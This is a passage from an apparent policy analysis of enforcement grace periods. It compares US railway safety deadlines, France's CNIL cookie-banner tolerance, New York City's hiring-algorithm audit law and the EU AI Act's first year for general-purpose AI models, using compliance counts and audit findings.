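Freight and passenger railways also progressed at different rates, although Congress had moved the same deadline for both. In early 2018 the freight companies had the system running on nearly twice as large a share of their track as the passenger railways did. In its September audit, GAO also found that the largest freight railways and Amtrak, the national passenger operator, were further ahead than most others in the later stages of the work. If doubt about the deadline were the main cause of delay, freight and passenger railways should have lagged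 by similar amounts. Differences in money and engineering staff seem a likelier explanation, which favours the capacity account.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because commuter railways could reasonably have thought enforcement less likely than a freight company would (*q*, the chance of enforcement in the earlier worked example, would be lower for them). Many are public agencies that carry large numbers of voters to work, and a government might hesitate to fine them or shut them down.

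Most of the delay also came before the first extension. Railways had seven years to meet the 2015 deadline, and by then none seemed ready. They may have expected Congress to extend the deadline, but the first extension cannot have created that expectation, because it had not yet happened. The extension certainly rewarded railways that had waited, but it is much less clear whether it made them slower afterwards.

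### The conditions on the second extension

To qualify for the second extension, a railway had to meet six criteria, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Statement on Positive Train Control Implementation*. Under the U.S. Code, it had to install all its hardware, acquire the radio spectrum it needed and complete required staff training by the end of 2018. It also had to submit a schedule for the remaining work, certify that it would finish on time and, in most cases, have begun running the system on at least part of its network.

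The extra time covered only what the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Background* calls "non-hardware, operational aspects". In a presentation to the industry, the Federal Railroad Administration (2018) gave testing, certification and work on compatibility with other railways as examples. It also said it had to approve the extra time for any railway that met the criteria. A railway therefore knew it would get the time if it did the work, and it gained nothing by lobbying the regulator.

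Conditions like these also make the authority's threat to enforce the law more believable. In 2015 an entire industry was not ready, and Congress could hardly have the law enforced against all of it. At the end of 2018 the regulator had to consider refusing only the few railways that had not installed their equipment, and it could punish one small commuter line without stopping the country's trains.

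Milestones also make the last deadline easier to defend, because the authority needs far less credibility at the end if it has already made firms do most of the work. Suppose that hardware accounts for 1.5 million of the 2 million cost of preparing in the earlier example. A railway that has already installed it needs to spend only another 0.5 million to finish, and will do so as long as *q* is above 0.1, rather than 0.4.

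Events in late 2018 suggest that the conditions mattered. About three months before the deadline, the U.S. Senate heard that nine commuter railways were at risk of missing the minimum criteria. By the end of the year, all 41 railways had filed documents claiming that they had either finished or qualified for more time. Only one, New Mexico Rail Runner Express, relied on a separate exception. This result was very different from 2015, although the regulator still had to check most of the railways' filings.

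Some of the late rush may instead have happened because railways learned the criteria late. Earlier in 2018, GAO found that the regulator had not systematically told commuter railways what the criteria were and had not focused its help on those most likely to miss them.

Almost all the railways received the full two years. GAO reported that several faced tight schedules at the end of 2019, which made problems with software and suppliers more serious. The regulator kept publishing the railways' progress every quarter, and nine months later less than 0.5 per cent of the required mileage was left. Because every railway finished, nobody learned what the government would have done to one that had not. The technology also had five more years to mature after 2015, which would have raised the completion rate under almost any rules.

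### The French tolerance of old cookie banners

Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device. Some remember a language setting, and others let advertising companies track people from site to site. A 2009 amendment to European law required websites to obtain consent for most cookies. *Droit, consentement et « dark patterns »* (Rossi and Hémont, 2023) notes that most sites still did not comply about ten years later. French websites therefore had little reason to fear punishment even before any relief from enforcement.

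The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, tightened the meaning of consent by requiring visitors to agree by a clear positive act. This conflicted with 2013 guidance from the French data protection authority, the CNIL, which allowed sites to treat scrolling or continued browsing as agreement. On 28 June 2019, the CNIL announced in *Online targeted advertisement* that it would replace the guidance in July and tolerate the old practice for 12 more months.

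The tolerance covered only practices that the old guidance had allowed. The CNIL kept checking compliance with other duties, such as getting some form of consent before placing cookies. In December 2020, while the tolerance was still in effect, it fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies. CNIL's *Cookies equally easily accepted or refused* (2021) notes that those decisions did not examine whether the companies' banners met the new rules. Other websites could still see that the CNIL was willing to fine very large companies.

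The period was originally due to end in the summer of 2020, twelve months after the announcement, but the date slipped. By July 2019, the CNIL was promising in *Cookies and other tracking devices* that the period would end six months after it published a practical recommendation, then due in the first quarter of 2020. Trade associations challenged the new guidelines, and in June 2020 the country's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État (2020), struck down their general ban on "cookie walls", which shut out visitors who refuse tracking. The CNIL published revised guidelines and the recommendation on 1 October 2020. It gave companies until the end of March 2021, as Bird & Bird's *Cookies and other tracking devices* reports, and did not move the date again.

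### The court's defence of the delay

La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, and another association, Caliopen, had asked the same court to annul the tolerance. The Conseil d'État (2019) refused in October 2019, holding that the CNIL has wide discretion over when to punish and may publish how it intends to use that power. The judges noted that the CNIL was still enforcing related rules and could act against especially serious breaches. They also accepted that the delay was meant to bring every company into compliance by summer 2020, and reasoned that sanctions would not have achieved this sooner.

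A legal commentary, *Ne pas sanctionner, c'est encore administrer* (2019), described this reasoning as based more on administrative convenience than on legal rigour. European lawmakers had already given companies time to adapt by adopting the GDPR in April 2016 and delaying its application until May 2018. The court had in effect let a national authority extend the period set by the European legislature.

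Later events support part of this criticism. Rossi and Hémont examined popular French websites in May and June 2020, around when the court expected full compliance, and found no banner that met their legal criteria. The court's claim that sanctions would not have worked faster is harder to test. Companies that received formal notices in 2021 usually corrected their banners within weeks, which suggests that the technical work was not large. But by then they had the final recommendation, which did not exist in 2019.

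### Notices and fines after March 2021

The CNIL prepared companies for the deadline. In February 2021 it wrote to more than 200 public bodies about the new rules, according to the National Law Review. On 18 May, seven weeks after the period ended, it sent formal notices to 20 organisations whose sites made cookies harder to refuse than to accept. They had one month to correct this or risk a fine of up to 2 per cent of turnover. All 20 did, and the CNIL then sent notices to about 40 more organisations, including four large digital platforms and three major banking companies.

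CNIL's *Refusing cookies should be as easy as accepting them* reports that in this second round, thirty organisations had complied, four had asked for more time because of technical or operational problems, and four had not replied. The authority said it would grant extensions only to organisations that justified them properly. In December the CNIL sent about 30 further notices, this time reaching universities, clothing companies and transport firms.

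The CNIL took the largest companies straight to sanction proceedings. On 31 December 2021 it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their sites made cookies harder to refuse than to accept. DLA Piper's *France cookies new record sanctions for tech giants* (2022) reports that both had three months to fix this or owe €100,000 for each day of delay. The daily charge matters because a company with Google's income could treat a single fine as a cost of doing business.

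The CNIL carried out 125 online checks and issued 94 orders over the whole campaign, according to CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023). Three-quarters of the organisations checked needed an order, even though the final rules had been out for six months. The CNIL chose whom to check, so this share may not hold for French websites in general. It closed the orders once the sites had complied. It also imposed eight cookie sanctions between 2020 and 2022, totalling €421 million, and says that some multinational companies changed their practices throughout Europe as a result.

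### How much websites changed

The best independent evidence is Rossi and Hémont's study. They recorded how cookie banners worked on the 99 most visited domains in France in 2020 and again in 2021. They checked the banners by hand to avoid losing sites that an automated script could not read. To pass, a banner had to state the purposes of the cookies, let visitors read the privacy policy before choosing, and offer an easy way to refuse or adjust tracking at the first step. It also could not treat scrolling, browsing or a stray click as consent.

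| What the banners did | 2020 (90 banners) | 2021 (89 banners) |
|---|---|---|
| Met all the study's criteria | 0% | 61% |
| Offered no equally easy way to refuse all trackers at the first step | 99% | 28% |
| Described consent as tacit, for instance through continued browsing | 63% | 8% |
| Disappeared when the visitor scrolled, as if consent had been given | 31% | 2% |
| Used design to steer visitors towards the "accept" button | 67% | 60.5% |

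These are large changes for a single year, given that websites had ignored the duty for a decade. The first year of relief seems to have produced very little, since companies had made almost no visible progress eleven months after the CNIL announced the tolerance. They may have been waiting for the authority to finish its rules, as the capacity account would predict, or they may have doubted that it would ever enforce them. Most of the visible change came after the CNIL had published both a final text and a firm date.

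The study cannot separate the effect of that date from the effect of the notices. Several of Rossi and Hémont's second-round screenshots date from late June and early July 2021, after the first 20 organisations had received orders. The online advertising industry had also released a new version of the technical standard behind much of the software that produces these banners, which could have changed many sites at once. The study covers no other country, so there is no way to tell how much would have changed without the CNIL.

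Some sites complied in form but found other ways to keep tracking people. Many began to claim a "legitimate interest" in tracking, which stayed on unless the visitor found the option to object, sometimes three clicks away. Others made visitors either accept everything or pay. The study covered only banners, not whether sites respected visitors' choices. In December 2021, the CNIL found that some sites displayed a proper button for refusing cookies but placed them even after visitors clicked it.

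The CNIL's own figures come closer to measuring tracking. For its baseline on 20 January 2021, the CNIL visited the 1,000 most popular French sites with a program that did not click, scroll or move the mouse, and recorded third-party cookies. Between then and August 2022, the share of sites that placed more than six of these cookies before the visitor made any choice fell from 24 to 12 per cent, and the share that placed none rose from 20 to 29 per cent.

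This improvement is smaller than the change in the banners. By August 2022, 71 per cent of sites still placed at least one third-party cookie before the visitor did anything. Some of those cookies may have been lawful, because a site can need them to function, and the CNIL warns that its count does not measure compliance. The baseline was also taken more than three months after the final rules, so sites that had prepared early would already look better, and the figures would understate the total change. But a site that switched from cookies to another way of tracking people would wrongly count as an improvement.

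*EU privacy rules spur platforms' behavior changes on cookies, CNIL official says* (Newman, 2026) reports survey findings from Bertrand du Marais, a CNIL commissioner. He said the share of internet users who refuse or actively manage cookies had roughly doubled since the 2020 guidelines, to about 40 per cent, and then stayed fairly stable. People can refuse only if sites let them, so the rise also suggests that many sites did. It is little evidence of whether sites honoured the refusals.

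Breaches of the cookie rules continued. CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) reports that the authority sanctioned 21 organisations over cookies and other trackers in 2025, five years after the guidelines. They included Google, whose €325 million fine was its third large French cookie fine since 2020. In October 2026 the CNIL fined two companies in the Fnac retail group a total of €7 million because their app used a tracker without consent. According to CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application*, it had inspected the app in March 2024, more than two years earlier. The number of sanctions depends partly on how many inspections the authority makes, and these cases do not show that compliance has fallen since 2022.

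### Dates, milestones and first cases

Both authorities eventually set a fixed date and kept it, but only after delays. Congress did not keep its first deadline, and the CNIL extended its original 12-month period to 21 months. These delays did not prevent high compliance later. Unlike the firms in the earlier counting rule, railways and websites could consider more than past deadlines, such as the conditions written into the 2015 law and the CNIL's fines against Google and Amazon in 2020.

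Companies in the two cases acted very differently while they waited. Railways had to install hardware, train people and report their progress, because the second extension depended on it. French websites had no intermediate duty, and a year into the relief their banners had changed little. The CNIL made up for this afterwards with quick and visible cases. It first sent notices to 20 organisations at once, with a one-month deadline, and these led to correction without a fine. The next companies to receive a notice could see that the authority had followed up on the first ones.

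Publishing measurements helped in both cases. In its quarterly reports, the rail regulator named the railways that were behind while there was still time to act. The CNIL began measuring ten weeks before its deadline, which was too late to learn much about how companies had used the relief but early enough to judge the agency's enforcement.

Much of the success probably came from the duties themselves rather than from how the authorities designed the relief. Both duties were unusually easy to verify. A stretch of track either has a working system or does not, and anyone with a browser can see whether a banner has a button for refusing cookies. Inspectors could check French websites from their desks, which is why only 125 checks could reach so many companies. Fixing a banner also cost little compared with the possible fine. The same terms of relief might not have worked for a duty that was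 expensive to meet and hard to inspect.

Some AI duties are as easy to check as a cookie banner. A regulator can open a chatbot to see whether it tells users that they are talking to a machine, or check whether an employer has published an audit. Other duties are harder to check, like the cookies behind the banner's button. If a company publishes a description of how it tested a model for dangerous abilities, a regulator can't tell from the description whether the tests were any good. In France, compliance with the visible part of the cookie rules improved much faster than compliance with the hidden part, so an AI regulator that inspected only notices and documents after a grace period could easily overestimate compliance.

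The CNIL may soon provide a better test of what companies learned from the cookie campaign. Du Marais told Newman that it is repeating the approach with mobile apps. It has published a recommendation and begun inspections, and in April 2026 it expected its first enforcement decisions over the following semesters. If companies learned from the cookie campaign that the CNIL's grace periods end in fines, app developers that went through that campaign should comply sooner than those that did not. Comparing the two groups would measure later compliance with a new duty under the same authority, which neither the railway record nor the cookie studies can do.

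## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The city twice delayed enforcing it, by about six months in total, and then enforced it mostly in response to complaints. Researchers have since searched for the documents that employers must publish and found very few. But a missing document does not prove a breach, because the law covers only some hiring tools and each employer decides whether the law covers its own.

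### What employers must do

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website before using the tool. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool and tell them which characteristics it assesses.

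The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If a tool selects candidates, each group's "impact ratio" is its selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a low ratio complies by publishing it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

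The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. The paper also notes that the law does not make clear whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting, so an employer cannot easily calculate how much it could owe.

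### Two delays and a disputed definition

The law took effect on 1 January 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, had published its first draft of the rules only in September 2022. On 12 December, the department postponed enforcement until 15 April, according to Debevoise's *New York City Delays Enforcement of Its Automated Employment Decision Tool Law* (2022). The department had received many comments on the draft and wanted a second public hearing. When it published the final rule in April, it postponed enforcement again, to 5 July, the business technology site CIO Dive reported.

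The department did not change the law's effective date, so this was announced non-enforcement. An employer that used an unaudited tool in spring 2023 was breaking the law, yet many later accounts, including Wright and colleagues' paper, give July 2023 as the effective date.

The department had good reasons to wait. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that the bias audit had been new and undefined, that her staff were not experts in AI or discrimination, and that the previous mayor's administration had given them no new resources for the work. The rules were also still changing. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked on these audits or knew the field. One said that the department had switched the required calculation from the average score to the median, which caused delays and extra work.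 An employer that prepared early could therefore have paid for an audit that no longer met the rules.

But before the rules were final, software vendors and employers could also lobby for a narrower law. The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The final rule limits this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The law therefore covers an employer that gives a tool's score 60 per cent of the weight and an interview 40 per cent, but not one that uses the same software with the weights reversed, unless it lets the score overrule its other conclusions.

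Civil society groups warned in January 2023 that employers would use this test to declare themselves exempt. The NYCLU (2023), a civil liberties group, told the department that its draft would "stymie the law's mandate". Industry groups wanted to keep the test, and the department kept it. Groves and colleagues conclude that lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Some of the researchers had submitted comments on the civil society side, but the auditors they interviewed also complained about the loopholes.

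### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure compliance. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

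They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit and 12 (about 4 per cent) a notice. These shares may overstate how common publication was, because the researchers had added employers whose audits they already knew about to the list from which they drew their sample. But the count of notices may be too low, because employers can lawfully send the notice by email or post and the students did not apply for any jobs.

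The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. The employer may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept the results private, or posted them where they are hard to find.

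This makes it impossible to calculate a compliance rate. If only covered employers publish audits and the students found every one, the share of employers with a published audit equals the share the law covers multiplied by the compliance rate among covered employers. The 14 audits from 267 employers could therefore reflect very different compliance rates, depending on how many of those employers the law covers.

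| Share of employers that the law covers (assumed) | Compliance rate among covered employers |
|---|---|
| 5.2% | 100% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 25% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 7% |

Even these assumptions are too simple. The students missed at least two audits, which employers later supplied, and one employer published an audit while insisting that the law did not apply to its tool.

The share of employers covered by the law can also change over time. If employers respond to the law by giving their tools less weight, fewer of them will need an audit, and the number of published audits will fall even if every covered employer complies. A study comparing audit counts before and after a delay could mistake this for falling compliance.

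Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used hiring algorithms elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs in order to comply. In a search for published audits, that employer would look the same as one that had ignored the law.

### The second year

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had 44 reports, some from software vendors with no duty to publish. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to manage job applications, but much of that software may fall outside the law.

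Their collection comes closer to measuring later compliance, because an employer that keeps using a covered tool needs a new audit every year. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other 12 employers or vendors may have stopped using or selling the tool, and some new audits may not yet have been due when the search ended. Still, at most 19 of the 44 reports are from 2024. Under the capacity account, publication should have grown as employers and auditors gained experience, but it does not seem to have done so.

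Many of the published audits were also incomplete or of doubtful value. The law requires employers to disclose when they began using the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date for 86 per cent of the audits. For 83 per cent, the tool had assessed some applicants whose race or sex was unknown. Some auditors did not use real applicants, and at least one generated the scores with a random-number function. Counting published audits therefore overstates how much the public has learned about bias in these tools.

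### Enforcement by complaint

In June 2025, Mayuga described the department's approach as "education-first" and said that it had not received a significant number of complaints. But applicants who get no notice can't easily tell that software scored their applications, so employers that ignore the law completely are among the least likely to attract complaints. The city also keeps no central register of audits that would show which employers had failed to renew theirs. When Gerchick and colleagues published their paper that month, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

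In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors judged the enforcement system "ineffective". A technology vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, says the department had received only two complaints in two years. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) also says there were very few, but gives no number.

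The state auditors tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. The vendor says they made only 12 calls, but the result still shows that a lack of complaints was poor evidence of compliance.

The department had also reviewed bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential breaches. The number of companies that broke the law may be lower than 17, because one company can account for several breaches and the auditors did not call any of them confirmed. Both reviews covered only published audits, so neither could identify employers that had failed to publish a required one. According to DLA Piper, the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding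 whether a company might be in breach.

### The city's response

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and write down its procedures. It also agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. This last step could make the most difference, because an inspector can't decide whether the law covers a tool without knowing how the employer uses its score.

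Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the department's commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff. Levine's early priorities have included pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decision-making, and the law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

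Lawyers and auditors now expect stricter enforcement. Washington Legal Foundation warns employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk, and in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCI Consulting advises them to prepare. But DCI sells bias audits and law firms sell compliance advice, so their warnings are weak evidence of what the city will do. The warnings also do not show that employers have changed their behaviour. Gerchick and colleagues' count cannot show how employers responded to the Comptroller's audit because it ended more than a year before the audit came out.

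### Delays, weak enforcement or narrow definitions

The two delays are the hardest of the three explanations to test. They applied to every employer in the city at once, and nobody appears to have counted audits before July 2023, so there is no comparison group or baseline. An extra six months could explain why an employer was unprepared that summer, but it cannot directly explain why one had published nothing by late 2024. The delays could have had a lasting effect if they led employers to doubt the department, as the credibility account predicts. Two years without a known penalty would have led to the same doubt, and the data cannot separate the two effects.

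The effects of weak enforcement are easier to distinguish from those of narrow definitions among employers that did publish an audit. Most of them had accepted that the law applied to them, so the definition cannot explain why so many left out required information. The delays don't easily explain it either, since an employer needs no extra time to state when it began using a tool. We would expect these omissions, and many of the possible breaches that the department missed, if employers thought nobody would check. Carelessness or confusion about the rules could also have caused some of them, but a competent inspection would have found them whatever the cause.

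Far more employers published nothing, and the data don't show whether weak enforcement or the law's definitions were the reason. The idea that the definition was too narrow is supported by the 23 employers that said they were outside the law, and by Groves and colleagues' interviews, in which auditors described clients who asked whether an audit was worth the resources. But only 26 employers replied to Wright and colleagues, and nobody checked whether the 23 were right. An employer may also read an ambiguous definition in its own favor when it doesn't expect an inspector to object. The narrow definition let employers avoid the law, and weak enforcement made it safe even for those the law covered to say they were outside it.

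Some employers may have had a stronger reason not to publish. An audit showing a low impact ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, and Wright and colleagues point out that a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines. If publishing an audit costs more than the fine for hiding it, the employer would not publish even if enforcement were certain (*q* = 1 in the earlier worked example).

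There is some evidence that employers held back bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although auditors had told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market were below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then refused to post the results. However, 53 per cent of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.8, so many employers and vendors were willing to publish an unflattering result.

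On this evidence, the narrow definition and the lack of checks probably did more than the delays to keep compliance low. The department's new approach could show how much each mattered. If the department starts inspecting employers under the same definition and published audits rise sharply, many employers had been covered all along and had ignored the law. If inspectors find that most tools fall outside the rule, stricter enforcement will achieve little until the city changes the definition.

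## The European Union's year without enforcement for general-purpose AI models

Unlike New York's hiring law, the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models have left a record of what companies did before enforcement began. Companies that released new models had to follow the rules from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not formally investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026. One rule requires companies to publish a document, and researchers searched for it both during the year without penalties and afterwards.

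The AI Act itself set both dates, and the Commission kept to the second. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but it did not propose changing the date for general-purpose models, as Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026).

### The duties, the code and the powers

The Act calls a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market a "provider". A provider must document the model, give other developers the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free open-source models usually need only the copyright policy and the summary, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026). For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August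 2027 to comply, EUbusiness reported.

Providers of the most capable models have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers, can designate others. Providers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce its risks.

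In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that providers can follow to show they meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission promised to place more trust in companies that signed and to send more requests for information to those that did not.

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model (with access to its source code if necessary) and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

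### A year of dialogue

According to EUbusiness, the Commission said in July 2025 that the AI Office would spend the first year working closely with providers, especially those that had signed the code, to help them comply. The office then held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers of the most advanced models gave it information and discussed how to improve their handling of systemic risks.

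These talks continued after the powers took effect. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission page written shortly before the August date, calls dialogue the "first tool of choice" and says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The office would use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough. Enforcement therefore began gently after the grace period, and a provider already talking to the office had little reason to expect a sudden fine.

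The office also prepared to enforce. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower channel and the appointment of a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. A separate channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), lets companies that build products on a model complain about its provider. This could work better than New York's complaints system, because these companies know when they have not received the documentation they need.

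Staffing is a weakness. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and says even fewer outside experts could test such models. In a report, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### What the summary of training data must contain

Most of a provider's duties involve confidential documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has met them. The training-data summary is an exception because the provider must publish it. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others find out whether the provider used their material, so that they can exercise their rights.

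The AI Office supplies a six-page template. The provider first describes itself, the model and the broad types of data it used. It then covers each source, including public datasets, licensed data, websites it scraped, data from its own users and data generated by other AI models. In the last part, the provider explains how it respected requests not to use certain content and how it removed illegal material.

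The office published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, a report by the news service MLex, describes uncertainty over one of the template's main requirements, a list of the top 10 per cent of web domains that a company scraped, ranked by volume. Nobody could have completed the template much before August, and some providers may have needed time to work out what it required. The capacity account would therefore predict some delay.

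The template also asks for less detail than some campaigners wanted. Open Future, a digital policy think tank, had proposed requiring exact figures for the size and composition of datasets, but the office asked only for broad ranges. Open Future complained about this in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*.

### From 5 summaries to 80

In December 2025, four months after the duty began, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) examined what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about GPT-5, Gemini 3 and the Mistral 3 models. All three had signed the code. Each had written only a few sentences about training data in its other documentation. OpenAI's passage mentioned public internet information, partner material, and content from users and human trainers, a description that could fit almost any large language model.

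In January, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz carried out a wider search, reported in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They began with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI. They used ordinary search engines and AI search tools, then checked the companies' model pages, legal pages and technical reports by hand. They found no public summaries of training content from any of the six.

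They then used an index of open-source AI to find summaries from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the company Bria AI. They counted five in total, including a file Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model that resembled the template but was not labelled as a summary under the Act.

In March the leading developers had still published nothing that met the requirement, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article by the same three researchers. They argued that if small teams could complete the form, well-funded companies could too. Later that month an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information, including through the summary. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported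 the remarks and added that companies "don't have to immediately" take a more active approach. By then the duty had applied to new models for almost eight months, but the penalties were not yet in force.

Blankvoort and Pandit's research group at Trinity College Dublin published its next count on 7 August, in the first week of enforcement. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) assessed 39 public summaries and reported that 20 were still missing. A running list on the group's website, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries by early December.

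| Date | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Not counted | Unknown |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66.1% |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63.5% |

The share is the number of summaries found divided by the total found and missing, which gives 39/59 in August and 80/126 in December. The number of summaries doubled in four months, but the number of models that needed one grew slightly faster.

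### What the grades measure

Blankvoort and colleagues broke the template into 242 questions and scored each answer 1 if sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not. They gave important questions more weight, averaged the scores and converted the averages into letter grades. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade reflects whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it.

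In January the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models scored 93 per cent (an A) for transparency, while Microsoft's file for Phi-4 scored 33 per cent (a D). Microsoft had answered the template's question about whether it used public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

The early publishers still ranked near the top in December. Fifteen of the 64 graded summaries had a B or better for transparency, and only one of them, for NVIDIA's Nemotron models, came from a large technology company. Another 46 had a C or C+, including nearly all of those from big firms. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness.

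The August review found that no provider had named the specific websites it scraped, although the template asks for them. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but not which version, so a publisher could not check whether its pages were included. Some wrote that they "may" filter out illegal content, which leaves it unclear whether they did. AI Accountability Lab concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick" their way out of the duty.

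The grades reflect the judgement of researchers who want more disclosure, and a C does not mean that a company broke the law. The researchers chose the weights and counted optional fields as mandatory, which lowers the grade of a provider that did only what the law requires. The comparison also favours providers with simple data. Bria AI had relatively little to disclose because it trained its model only on licensed material. A company that had scraped much of the web would find the form harder to fill in and might have more to lose by being precise.

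### How far to trust the counts

Some of the rise between January and August may come from better searching. The researchers found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages only by accident, after a lot of manual work, and OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the Act. A summary published in spring could have been missed until summer. The near-absence of summaries from large firms in January is more certain, because other evidence supports it. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that month that they were still working to understand the requirements, and in March the AI Office official confirmed that the larger firms were hesitant.

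The number of missing summaries is less reliable than the number found, because it depends on what counts as a separate model. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is only a variant of Luna, one document may be enough. A company that publishes one summary for three versions of a model has covered 100 per cent of its models if the versions count as one model, and 33 per cent if they count as three.

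The researchers said in August that they intended to treat cases like Luna and Sol as separate models, and the December list does so. This change could explain the entire fall in the share. If five of the 46 missing models were covered by another model's summary, the December figure would be 80/121, or 66.1 per cent, the same as in August.

Other omissions make compliance look better than it is. The August review found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and named Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Xiaomi and Moonshot among those with recent models. None of these five is in either of the December lists, though ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had published summaries by then. GPT-5, the first model in Open Future's complaint, is also missing from both lists.

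Nobody knows how many models should have a summary. Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, hosts more than three million, but most are probably variants or too specialised to qualify. In September 2026, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than four million descriptions of models, datasets and applications there, and only 1,394 mentioned the AI Act. This count doesn't measure compliance, since a provider can meet the Act's requirements without naming it. As in New York, some developers decide for themselves that the law does not cover them. One claimed an exemption because its model fell below 10²³ calculations, a threshold that is only a guide in non-binding Commission advice.

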